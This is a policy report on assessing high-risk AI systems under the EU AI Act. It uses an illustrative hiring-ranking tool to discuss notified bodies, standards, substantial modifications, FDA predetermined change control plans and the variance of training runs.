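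The PIP case is stronger evidence against announced visits and reliance on documents than against letting companies pay their assessors. PIP paid TÜV, and the fee may explain why TÜV didn't look harder, but the case doesn't establish that the fee caused the failure. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it, and an assessor on a state salary who also announced every visit and tested nothing would probably have missed the fraud too.

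The AI Act answers the concern with several safeguards:

- Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not do consultancy that could compromise their judgement.
- They must tell other notified bodies about certificates they have refused or withdrawn, which makes it harder for a provider to shop around.
- National authorities monitor them and can suspend or withdraw their designation. The Commission can step in if a state fails to act.
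- Providers can't choose the assessor for certain systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, such as a biometric system built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the notified body, although the provider still pays.

These rules guard against conflicts of interest better than against deception. After the PIP scandal, EU medical device law began to require surprise audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires "periodic audits" but doesn't mention surprise visits. It improves on the arrangements in the PIP case by requiring the notified body to run its own tests when it finds the provider's tests inadequate. However, an assessor whom the provider has deceived may see no reason to run them.

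None of this protects the applicants the tool ranks, because the company that assesses the tool also profits from selling it.

### Missing standards and misleading certificates

Providers need standards to turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into something they can check. By autumn 2026 they had one, EN 18286, on quality management systems, and the others in the series were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the European standards bodies approved EN 18286 in June. They had published it by the end of July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal carried the Commission's decision.

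The availability of standards matters most for biometrics, where a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that its system meets the requirements. If neither is available in December 2027, biometric providers will have to use a notified body. The ranking tool's provider will use internal control whether or not the standards are ready, but without them it must write its own detailed account of how the tool meets each requirement.

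EN 18286 covers how a company in any sector runs its work, so it can't specify how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may miss. The same limitation applies to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems that some companies use in their marketing. An auditor who certifies a company against it checks whether the company assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, sets objectives and follows its own procedures. If the software company had set a failure limit of 10%, measured 8% and filed the result properly, it could keep its certificate even though the tool missed 3,200 qualified applicants a month instead of the 800 that the employer agreed to.

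Jacobs and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that audit management systems, while ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products. In their view, accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't by itself make a body competent to assess a technical system. The European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII assessments because they involve more than an audit of procedures. An employer that receives a certificate can check which accreditation the certifier holds, and whether the certificate names the ranking tool and its version or only the company.

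### The ranking tool under internal control

In this illustrative example, the software company plans to launch in January 2028. It freezes the configuration and runs the tool on all 40,000 applications the employer received in one past month. Two recruiters who can't see the ranking then judge a random sample of 2,000 applications. They find 20 qualified applicants below the cut-off, which is a failure rate of 1%. The true rate for such applications probably lies between 0.6% and 1.5% (a 95% confidence interval), so the tool meets the 2% limit.

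The sample includes only about 100 people from the group that makes up 5% of applicants. Even one failure among them would be consistent with a true rate above 5%. The company therefore has the recruiters judge 1,000 of the 2,000 applications the group sent that month. They find ten failures, so the true rate is plausibly between 0.5% and 1.8%, just inside the group's limit of 2%.

The company then works through Annex VI:

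- *Quality system.* An employee who didn't build the tool picks five recent prompt edits and looks for a retest and an approval for each. One edit has no retest, so the company corrects its release procedure.
- *Technical documentation.* The same employee compares each requirement with the evidence in the file and tries to reconstruct 20 rankings from the logs.
- *Development process.* The design record promises that the tool removes graduation years before the model reads an application. The employee finds that the extraction program leaves them in when they appear inside a table.

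The company repairs the extraction program. Because the repair changes the configuration, the company runs the applications through the tool again and has the new rankings compared with the recruiters' judgements. A manager signs the declaration only after this comparison. The employer's head of recruitment still has to confirm the conditions that the parties agreed at the design stage.

The results cover applications from one past month, but don't show how recruiters will use the ranking. The Act allows providers to test listed systems under real conditions before launch, subject to safeguards. A short trial with a few vacancies could therefore provide early evidence of how recruiters use the ranking.

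### What an assessment costs

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission assumed that an average high-risk system was worth about €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. A deployer would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The supporting study estimated that a provider with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

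The verification estimate looks low for the ranking tool. If two recruiters judge the same 3,000 applications and each spends three minutes on every one, they need 300 hours in total. At €30 an hour, that costs €9,000, not including the cost of examining the documents. The employer's weekly recheck of 100 cases takes five hours, or about €7,800 a year, which would use up nearly all of the Commission's allowance for oversight. One expensive example doesn't prove the Commission wrong, because it was estimating an average across very different systems, several years before the rules took their final form. But a provider that budgets €3,000 for verification probably can't afford a test large enough to check the limit for a small group.

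### How to recognise a paper-only assessment

The software company could have completed Annex VI far more cheaply. It could have confirmed that its written procedures existed, read its own documentation, found it complete and signed. The declaration and the CE marking would look exactly the same. The difference lies in the file:

| What to ask for | A real assessment | A paper-only assessment |
|---|---|---|
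| Test reports | Dated before the declaration and signed by the testers | Missing, or dated after the declaration |
| Configuration tested | Matches the one on sale, including prompts and model version | An earlier version, or none stated |
| Results | Failure rates for job applications, overall and by group | The vendor's general test scores |
| Evidence of control | Records of particular edits, retests and approvals | A policy that requires retests |
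| Problems found | Defects, repairs and repeated tests | None |

Any of these signs may have an innocent explanation. A simple, well-built system might pass every test the first time. The last row is still a useful place to start, because people who examine a complicated system closely usually find something wrong.

An inspector could check more directly by running 50 of the 2,000 test applications through the tool again and comparing the results with those on file. A few applicants near the cut-off may get a different outcome, because the model's scores vary between runs. If the company can't find the applications, or can't say which configuration produced the results, it can't show that it ran the test.

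Regulators can demand the technical documentation, but the employer can do so only if its contract allows it. Before signing, the employer should ask for the right to see the test reports and repeat a sample of the tests.

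## Deciding which changes count as material

The software company signed its declaration for one configuration of the ranking tool, but the tool will keep changing, and the company can't repeat the whole assessment each time. It needs a way to decide, for each change, whether it can still rely on the old results.

### What the AI Act treats as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification by three conditions:

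1. Someone changes the system after it has gone on the market or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
3. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

If all three hold, the law treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that the definition leaves a good deal of room for interpretation.

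The first condition excludes changes outside the system, such as applicants' growing use of AI to write their résumés. A change can therefore be material without being a substantial modification. The company may then have no legal duty to reassess the tool, even though it no longer has good reason to trust the tool's old results.

The word "foreseen" in the second condition is hard to apply when a system changes as it runs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Commission has not addressed whether a provider has "foreseen" drift that stays within limits but is otherwise unpredictable. The ranking tool's memory raises this question because the software company knew the memory would fill with notes from recruiters' feedback, but not what the notes would contain.

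The third condition doesn't specify how much a change must affect compliance. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) adopts the strictest reading, under which any change to the recorded configuration is a substantial modification. This rule is easy to apply, but it would require a new assessment even when a provider corrected a spelling mistake in a prompt. On the loosest reading, only a change that makes the system break a requirement counts. Since the Act sets no maximum failure rate, a provider whose new prompt raised the rate from 1% to 1.3%, or even to 3%, could argue that the system still had "appropriate accuracy".

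CERRE proposes a test in between, under which a change is material if it significantly affects performance or qualities such as bias and robustness. That seems the most workable of the three tests, though someone still has to set a numerical threshold for "significantly". The ranking tool's owners could use the thresholds they already agreed on, which are 1.5% for an investigation and 2% for the limit.

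The Commission planned to develop guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but there was no sign of them by late November.

### How other fields draw the line

The Act's definition comes from EU product law. According to CERRE, the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on that law, treats a changed product as new if three conditions are met: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee; the hazard is different or the risk has risen; and someone then supplies the product or puts it into use. Because of the second condition, a prompt edit that cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% and created no new hazard would not make the tool a new product under the Blue Guide. It might under the AI Act's wording, because an improvement can also "affect" compliance.

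The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, defines "substantial modification" much as the AI Act does. The Commission published final, non-binding guidance on it in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, says a software update may be substantial if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risk or affects compliance. CERRE adds that the draft guidance directed manufacturers to look for new routes of attack and for changes in the likelihood or impact of known attacks.

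The amount of code in an update matters little under this approach. A "remember me" button takes few lines to write, but it leaves login data on the user's device, where a thief could steal it. Even a security fix can count as a material change. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, gives the example of an update that adds a connection outsiders can reach and that the original risk assessment did not foresee.

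Operators of US nuclear plants use a more detailed test. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change its plant without the regulator's prior approval if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone and the answer to all of eight questions is no. In the version adopted in 1999, the operator has to ask whether the change would:

1. make an accident covered by the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent;
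2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
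8. depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis.

EU banking law has relied more on the size of a change's effect. Many banks use their own models to work out how much capital to hold against bad loans. Under Regulation 529/2014, as first adopted, a bank needed its supervisor's permission for a model change that cut its total risk-weighted credit exposures by at least 1.5%, or cut the risk-weighted exposures covered by the model by at least 15%. Some kinds of change needed permission whatever their size, and for the rest the bank only had to notify the supervisor. The EU has since reformed its capital rules, so these percentages may no longer apply.

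| Test | What it mainly measures | If the change counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Purpose; compliance with requirements | New conformity assessment |
| Blue Guide | Purpose and performance; hazard; level of risk | Treated as a new product |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Purpose; compliance; probability and consequence of attacks | Treated as a new product |
| US nuclear rule | Probability; consequence; new hazards; safety limits; method | Licence amendment before the change |
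| EU bank-model rule of 2014 | Size of the change in the model's output; certain listed changes | Supervisor's permission before the change |

Several of the nuclear questions transfer well to hiring. Suppose the employer starts barring rejected applicants from reapplying for a year. The failure rate stays at 1%, but each failure now excludes a qualified person from a year of vacancies instead of a single vacancy. A test that measured only the rate would miss this. The question about method is also useful. If a language model replaces the two recruiters who judge the employer's test applications, a failure rate of 1% may no longer mean what it meant in the baseline, even if the ranking tool hasn't changed.

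The bank rule suggests that the company could first run the old and new versions on the same applications and count how many names on the shortlist change. This takes little work because nobody has to judge who is qualified. If 600 of 4,000 names change after a supposedly cosmetic edit, the company should find out why. The count alone doesn't prove that the edit is harmful or safe. The newly listed applicants may be better than the ones they replaced, and even if few names change, all the applicants who drop off the list could belong to one small group.

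### Four places to look for a change

CERRE sorts changes into four layers:

- *Model.* The provider fine-tunes the model on different data, for example, or changes its architecture. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model. For the ranking tool, this layer also includes the vendor's new versions.
- *System.* Someone connects a new tool or data source, or revises the standing prompt.
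- *Safeguards.* Someone adjusts a filter or a safety threshold. The employer might switch off the rule that sets aside incomplete applications.
- *Organisation.* Human oversight changes, or responsibility for monitoring passes to someone else. The employer might cut its recruiters from eight to four.

Changes in the first three layers usually leave a trace in software that someone can compare with the recorded configuration, provided the vendor reports new versions, but changes in the organisational layer may leave none. If four recruiters no longer have time to search below the cut-off, the software company's change log won't show it. The employer would have to report staffing changes to the software company for anyone to assess their effect.

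A change can also be material before it alters any result. *Update Opacity* (2026), which sorts changes by whether they call for a new assessment under the AI Act, notes that data governance is one of the Act's core requirements. If the company adds training data from an unknown source, it may no longer comply, even if the failure rate is still 1%.

### When an update harms a system nobody touched

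Changes can also spread between systems. CERRE illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications from surgery. System B uses this estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients' vital signs on the ward and alerts staff if a patient gets worse. It applies a looser alert threshold to patients whom A rated low-risk, to spare staff false alarms. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

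A's provider then recalibrates its system on a larger and more recent set of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider declared this kind of update in advance in a change control plan, so the update alone is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score from A no longer means what it did when the other vendors validated their systems. Suppose A used to rate an 80-year-old high-risk and now rates her low-risk. Even if the new rating is better, C will wait for worse vital signs before it alerts anyone. C's vendor may have tested the looser threshold mostly on younger patients, who can tolerate a later alert.

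CERRE concludes that the combined system may have become riskier even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification, and that the law doesn't make clear who should respond. The hospital seems best placed to respond because only it is certain to know that the four systems are connected. Before accepting A's update, it could run C on past patients' records with A's new scores and see which alerts are delayed.

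The same thing could happen in hiring. Suppose the employer has another program that invites everyone who scores above 80 to an online test, and the vendor's new model scores every applicant five points lower. The ranking wouldn't change, so a test of the ranking tool would find nothing wrong, but the employer would invite fewer people. The table of parts from the design review should therefore list every program that uses the tool's scores.

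### Grading changes to the ranking tool

The software company can grade most changes with four questions:

1. Does the written purpose still cover the use? If not, the change is material.
2. Does the change add a new kind of data, a new function or a new way to fail? If so, it is material.
3. Did the first assessment cover this change and set limits for it? If so, the company checks that the results stay within them.
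4. If the first three questions don't settle the matter, how does the new configuration perform on the saved test applications, compared with the baseline? The change is material if the overall rate or the group's rate crosses the agreed level for an investigation.

The grades below apply these questions to eleven changes. The third column is a judgement about the law, which official guidelines could overturn.

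| Change | Material? | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer corrects a typing error in a job description | No | No | The assessed design lets the employer edit job descriptions |
| Company rewords the prompt but keeps the criteria | Retest decides | Only if results change significantly | Different wording can shift scores |
| New prompt marks down career gaps | Yes | Probably | The new criterion may count against parents and people who have been ill |
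| Company retrains the model on the last 12 months of applications | Retest decides | Depends on the results and on what the company planned | The kind of data is the same, but some groups may do worse |
| Employer lowers the cut-off, so the shortlist grows from 4,000 to 6,000 | Check of recruiters' work decides | Probably not, if the company assessed that cut-off | Failures fall, but recruiters have more to read |
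| Vendor replaces the model | Yes | Probably, unless the company planned for it | All the baseline results came from the old model |
| Company adds analysis of video recordings | Yes | Yes | The data and the function are both new |
| Employer uses the tool for promotions | Yes | Yes | The purpose statement excludes this use |
| Employer uses the tool for warehouse jobs | Yes | Probably | The purpose statement covers only office jobs |
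| Recruiters stop searching below the cut-off | Yes | Unclear | Oversight is weaker, but the software is the same |
| More applicants write with AI | Retest on recent applications decides | No | Nobody changed the system, but the results may differ |

In CERRE's hiring example, a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it for promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds video analysis. CERRE considers these changes together likely to be a substantial modification if nobody assessed them beforehand. It leaves open whether the same is true if the retailer only extends the tool to all its jobs, retrains it, adjusts the cut-off or receives a new model from the vendor.

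Retraining a hiring tool is hard to grade because it can help applicants overall and still harm some of them. Total failures could drop from 400 to 360 a month while failures in a group that makes up 5% of applicants rise from 20 to 50, above the group's limit of 40. The new training data may also include decisions that recruiters made after seeing the tool's ranking, in which case the model would partly learn from its own output.

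A lower cut-off reduces failures almost by definition, since a failure is a qualified applicant who falls below it. But reviewing 2,000 more applications at three minutes each takes recruiters another 100 hours a month. To find the time, they may stop searching manually below the cut-off, which was part of the oversight plan. The company could avoid much of the uncertainty by testing a range of cut-offs before launch and blocking settings outside that range.

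CERRE finds it unclear when a purpose that expands within one listed use, such as recruitment, has changed enough to count as material. The decision is easier for warehouse jobs because the ranking tool's purpose statement names office jobs, and nobody tested the tool on anything else.

The company also needs to record why it gave each grade, and should include the date and the person responsible. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes questions about how a provider defines a relevant change and distinguishes it from a minor one.

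### When a changed system is a new system

Deciding whether a modified AI system is still the same system resembles the philosophical problem of whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies a theory of artefact identity to the AI Act. On this account, an AI system remains the same if three things do not change: what it is designed to do, the list of commitments that define proper functioning (such as accuracy and fairness), and how well it meets those commitments overall.

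Ferrario's example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but clinicians find the explanations are now useless and want a full reassessment. Ferrario's account mostly supports the clinicians, because the new constraints and explanations changed the list of commitments. An assessor who checked only purpose and accuracy would have concluded, like the provider, that the system was the same.

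The third part of the account is harder to use. If performance must stay exactly the same, almost any update creates a new system. But if small differences are allowed, a long series of updates can produce a system very unlike the original, even though each version counts as the same as the one before. Ferrario also combines the commitments into a single overall level, so a gain in accuracy could offset a loss in fairness. A separate limit for each commitment is safer for the ranking tool.

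Whether a change is material also determines who is responsible for the system. CERRE explains that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version. If the employer uses the ranking tool for promotions, it must assess and document a system that it didn't build. The original provider must then cooperate, but CERRE finds no explicit duty on the employer to tell the provider about the change. Until someone complains, the software company may not know that its tool is being used to choose managers. A contract clause requiring the employer to give notice of any new use would close this gap.

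### Ways to stay below the line

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe how companies might obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. Because the Act was new, they had little direct evidence and drew many of their examples from other industries. Chrysler, for instance, designed a small vehicle in 2001 to count as a light truck, which faced less strict environmental rules than passenger cars.

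They predict that deployers will adapt a system through its prompts instead of fine-tuning its model, to avoid a substantial modification. This shouldn't work under Article 3(23), which covers any change to the system, whatever the technique. A prompt telling the system to mark down career gaps can do as much harm as retraining it to do the same. In practice the tactic may work quite well, because a prompt edit looks minor and the provider usually assesses its own changes.

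Rules based on technique are easier to get around. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes Commission guidelines under which a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 ways to adapt an existing model and cites the criticism that a computation threshold may miss techniques such as knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model. These techniques need very little computation but can change behaviour substantially.

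A provider can also split one big change into several small ones. The 2014 bank regulation forbade banks to split a material change into less material parts, and required them to choose the more serious category when in doubt. The software company and the employer could copy both rules into their contract. A provider can also hide a new feature in a security fix. According to a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), it doesn't matter whether a feature arrives separately or with a security update.

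Perhaps the most effective way to keep later changes from counting as material is to define the first assessment so broadly that hardly any of them are unforeseen. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for the provider. A provider that has tested its tool on many kinds of job should be free to sell it for all of them, but breadth becomes a problem when the stated scope is wider than the evidence.

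An assessor can therefore ask for evidence across the whole scope. Recruiters' judgements on 3,000 applications for office jobs cost about €9,000, so equally good evidence for five kinds of job would cost about €45,000. A provider that has paid for this can reasonably extend the tool to warehouse jobs without a new assessment, but a provider that tested only office jobs and declared its scope as "all jobs" can't. A scope of "any suitable language model" is even harder to support, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. At most, the provider can commit to tests that each new model must pass, as it would in a plan for pre-approved changes.

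Under internal control, no outsider has to check the scope before launch. The employer is best placed to object, but a broad purpose may suit the employer too.

### Small changes that add up

Small changes can accumulate even when nobody is trying to evade the rules. If the company compares each prompt edit only with the version before it, six edits that each add 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate can all pass and together break the 2% limit. In a test on 2,000 applications, each edit adds only about four failures, which is easy to mistake for the model's normal variation between runs. All six together raise the number of failures from 20 to 44, which is much easier to notice.

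The simplest remedy is to compare each version with the baseline from the last full assessment as well as with the version before it. The third edit would then bring the rate to 1.6%, above the 1.5% at which the company has to investigate. This works only if the baseline stays fixed until the next full assessment. If the company could reset it after every successful test, it would again be comparing each version only with the one before it.

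CERRE suggests, as an option for the EU's AI Office, a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns that the burden needs weighing. The check would also help because Article 3(23) refers to "a change", so a provider could argue that each minor update should be judged separately and that none is substantial.

For the ranking tool, such a check might take place every six months. The company would test the current version on the original 3,000 applications, to measure the effect of its own edits, and on a recent sample that it has never used for testing. It needs the recent sample because developers who keep adjusting a prompt until it does well on the same applications may end up with one that does well only on those. Judging each new sample would cost up to another €9,000, so the company might use a smaller sample when it has made few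 changes.

### What a low threshold costs

CERRE's main worry is the opposite, that if too many changes count as substantial, providers may leave their systems alone instead of improving them. The worry is reasonable even though CERRE's members include companies with an interest in light rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents.

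Suppose an update would cut the ranking tool's failure rate from 1% to 0.7%, so that 120 fewer qualified applicants a month would wrongly miss the shortlist. If the new assessment took six weeks, about 165 people would miss the shortlist because of the delay. The company might instead decide the update wasn't worth the trouble, and 120 people would continue to miss out every month.

Software makers had a similar concern about security fixes, where a delay leaves users open to attack. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, raised it during the consultation on the Cyber Resilience Act guidance. The group welcomed the final guidance for reducing the risk that routine fixes would bring disproportionate burdens.

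Reassessing only what a change affects would help. The Blue Guide doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, and Orrick reports the same approach in the Cyber Resilience Act guidance. The AI Act's concept of substantial modification comes from the same body of law, so assessments under the Act can probably be limited in the same way. After repairing the program that extracts text from files, the software company would need new ranking results but wouldn't need to re-examine its complaints procedure.

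The company can also set one threshold for testing and a higher one for reassessment. It can reuse the recruiters' judgements of the saved applications for any new version as long as the definition of a qualified applicant stays the same, so testing every prompt edit costs little more than running the model. The company can then reserve the more expensive reassessment for changes that alter the purpose, add a new hazard or push a result past an agreed level.

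An auditor can check afterwards whether the company set the higher threshold sensibly. If the change log shows 60 edits in a year and the company graded every one as minor, the auditor can pick ten, run the saved applications through the versions from before and after each edit, and see whether those edits were in fact minor.

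## Getting planned changes approved in advance

The software company knows before launch that it will retrain the ranking tool, because jobs and applicants change. If the original assessment covers the retraining and the tests each new version must pass, the company may not need a new assessment every time. The most developed scheme of this kind is the predetermined change control plan in US medical device regulation.

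### The FDA's three-part plan

Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorise such plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the agency reviews the two together. The manufacturer may then make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The current guidance for devices that use AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe three parts, the same as in the version of December 2024:

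- *Description of modifications.* The manufacturer lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether the change will apply to every device or only at certain sites.
- *Modification protocol.* The manufacturer explains how it will develop, test and release each change, and sets the pass criteria in advance.
- *Impact assessment.* The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, first separately and then for all the changes together.

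FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that a plan is optional, but once the agency has authorised one, the manufacturer has to follow it. A device changed in breach of its plan is generally illegal to sell, and the agency can have it seized. Changes to the plan itself usually need a new application.

The FDA doesn't intend to review the adequacy of a change again if the manufacturer follows the plan. The original review may therefore be the only time an outsider examines the tests before the new version reaches patients.

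### What the protocol must settle

FDA divides the protocol into four subjects:

- *Data.* The manufacturer describes how it will collect new data, how it will decide the right answer for each case, and how it will keep test data away from the developers. The data should represent the people on whom the device will be used.
- *Retraining.* It states which parts of the model may change and what will start a retraining, such as a set amount of new data. It also explains how it will prevent overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training cases and does badly on new ones.
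- *Performance tests.* It fixes the study design, measures, pass criteria and statistical methods. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, and checks that qualities it didn't mean to change haven't got worse.
- *Rollout.* It explains how it will install the update, tell users what has changed and monitor the results. FDA also asks whether there will be criteria for returning to an earlier version.

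If a new version fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the version. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. In hiring, for example, the recruiters who judged the test applications might have received the wrong job description. A company with a deadline could find such an excuse too easily, so someone outside the development team should have to approve any repeat.

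### Changes that don't belong in a plan

FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They must keep the device within its intended use. The agency's hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Probably needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies | Predicting emergencies before they begin |
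| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a thermal camera, or directly by patients |
| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Retraining to find more of them | Detecting collapsed lungs |
| Ventilator advice software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

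In the X-ray example, the new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer still needs a new application because the plan doesn't include that function. In the ventilator example, the plan includes the change, but the manufacturer can't use the agreed reference standard, the method for deciding the right answer.

The software company could easily make the same mistake by replacing the recruiters who judge its test applications with a cheaper AI judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial programs that write doctors' notes. Changing only the AI judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

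### A thin record, and new questions about generative AI

FDA's guidance doesn't report how many authorised devices have a plan or how their updates turned out. It mentions only that most of the applications with plans reviewed by December 2024 were for machine learning devices. The argument for plans is therefore mostly one of principle, that a company can less easily skew tests in its favour if it fixes them in advance. That is a good argument, but it doesn't show that patients are as safe as they would be with a review of every change.

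In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a proposed policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report by the professional association RAPS, quotes the agency as saying that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical.

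*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists options for modified devices that range from records in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before each change. Change control plans are one possible mechanism. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to a foundation model that another company supplies. One idea is that the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with FDA, and device makers could refer to that file in their applications. This would help the regulator more than the device maker, who might still not see the information.

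FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* reports that the paper also suggests checking devices in use through regular benchmark tests, clinicians' review of samples and monitoring for declining performance. These checks matter more if tests before release can cover only a small part of what a device might do. The ranking tool is easier to test than a device that writes free text, because a recruiter can judge whether a qualified applicant fell below the cut-off.

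Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years. The FDA first described change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper and did not issue final guidance on them for AI devices until December 2024.

### The AI Act's exception for systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV adds that the documentation must explain how the provider will keep the system compliant.

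The phrase "continue to learn" fits the ranking tool's memory, which fills up as recruiters use the tool, but it fits the software company's quarterly retraining less well. For retraining, the company can probably rely on the general definition in Article 3(23), under which a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment isn't a substantial modification. Under either provision, the plan has to be in the file when the company signs its declaration. A plan written a year later wouldn't cover any changes until the next full assessment.

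The main difference from the US scheme is who approves the plan. FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a hiring tool approves its own plan under internal control. The Act also doesn't prescribe a protocol or state what must happen when a new version fails its tests, so a plan as vague as "We will retrain every quarter and check accuracy" might satisfy a lenient reader. FDA's three parts are a better template, and the employer can insist on them in the contract.

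### Drift within limits, by an unpredictable path

Suppose the provider predicts that the memory will change how the tool ranks people and sets a 2% limit on its failure rate. After six months the failure rate is still 1.2%, but the tool has learned from recruiters' notes to favour graduates of three universities. The provider foresaw a change within the limit, but not this preference, and the law is unclear on whether that is enough.

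The best argument for accepting limits is that nobody can predict exactly what a learning system will learn. If providers had to foresee how the system would change, the exception would cover almost nothing. The FDA also leans towards limits, suggesting that makers of devices that update automatically set boundaries for the range of updates. But Article 43(4) refers to predetermined changes to the system *and* its performance, and a limit on the failure rate covers only performance. It also can't catch a problem that nobody measures, such as a preference for certain universities.

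*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk AI agents with untraceable drift can't currently meet the Act's requirements. This suggests a workable compromise in which drift counts as foreseen if the provider has named its source, set limits for each requirement and group, and kept enough records to trace what changed. The software company could save a daily copy of the memory and test for the effect of particular details, such as an applicant's university. Regulators may still reject this reading, so a cautious company would also clear the memory regularly or let it change only at scheduled releases.

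### Why approving a procedure is different from approving a model

An assessor who approves a retraining plan is approving models that don't exist yet. Even with the same data and software, two training runs produce different models, because chance affects the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. Most of the resulting models may work well while a few fail badly.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned nine language models with four different amounts of data each, which gave 36 recipes, their term for a complete training set-up, including the base model and the data. They ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. Each run trained a model to detect whether an answer to a question was made up. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on genuine and on made-up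 answers, so a model that guesses scores about 0.50. They counted a score below 0.70 as a failure and set a tolerance of one failed run in ten.

The average score was a poor guide to reliability. Of the 27 recipes that averaged above 0.70, 15 failed in more than a tenth of their runs. One recipe averaged 0.884 and usually scored about 0.97, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below 0.70, several of them close to chance. A publisher could release one of the good runs and truthfully report 0.97, but a customer who repeated the training would have about a one in five chance of getting a bad model.

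The proposed "recipe card" reports how many runs the publisher made, how many failed, and an upper limit on the true failure rate. If a recipe fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A recipe that fails one time in ten has a 0.9²² ≈ 9.8% chance of completing 22 runs without a failure, so it takes 22 such runs to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10%. Showing a rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing a rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence takes 459. Only nine of the 36 recipes met the 10% standard.

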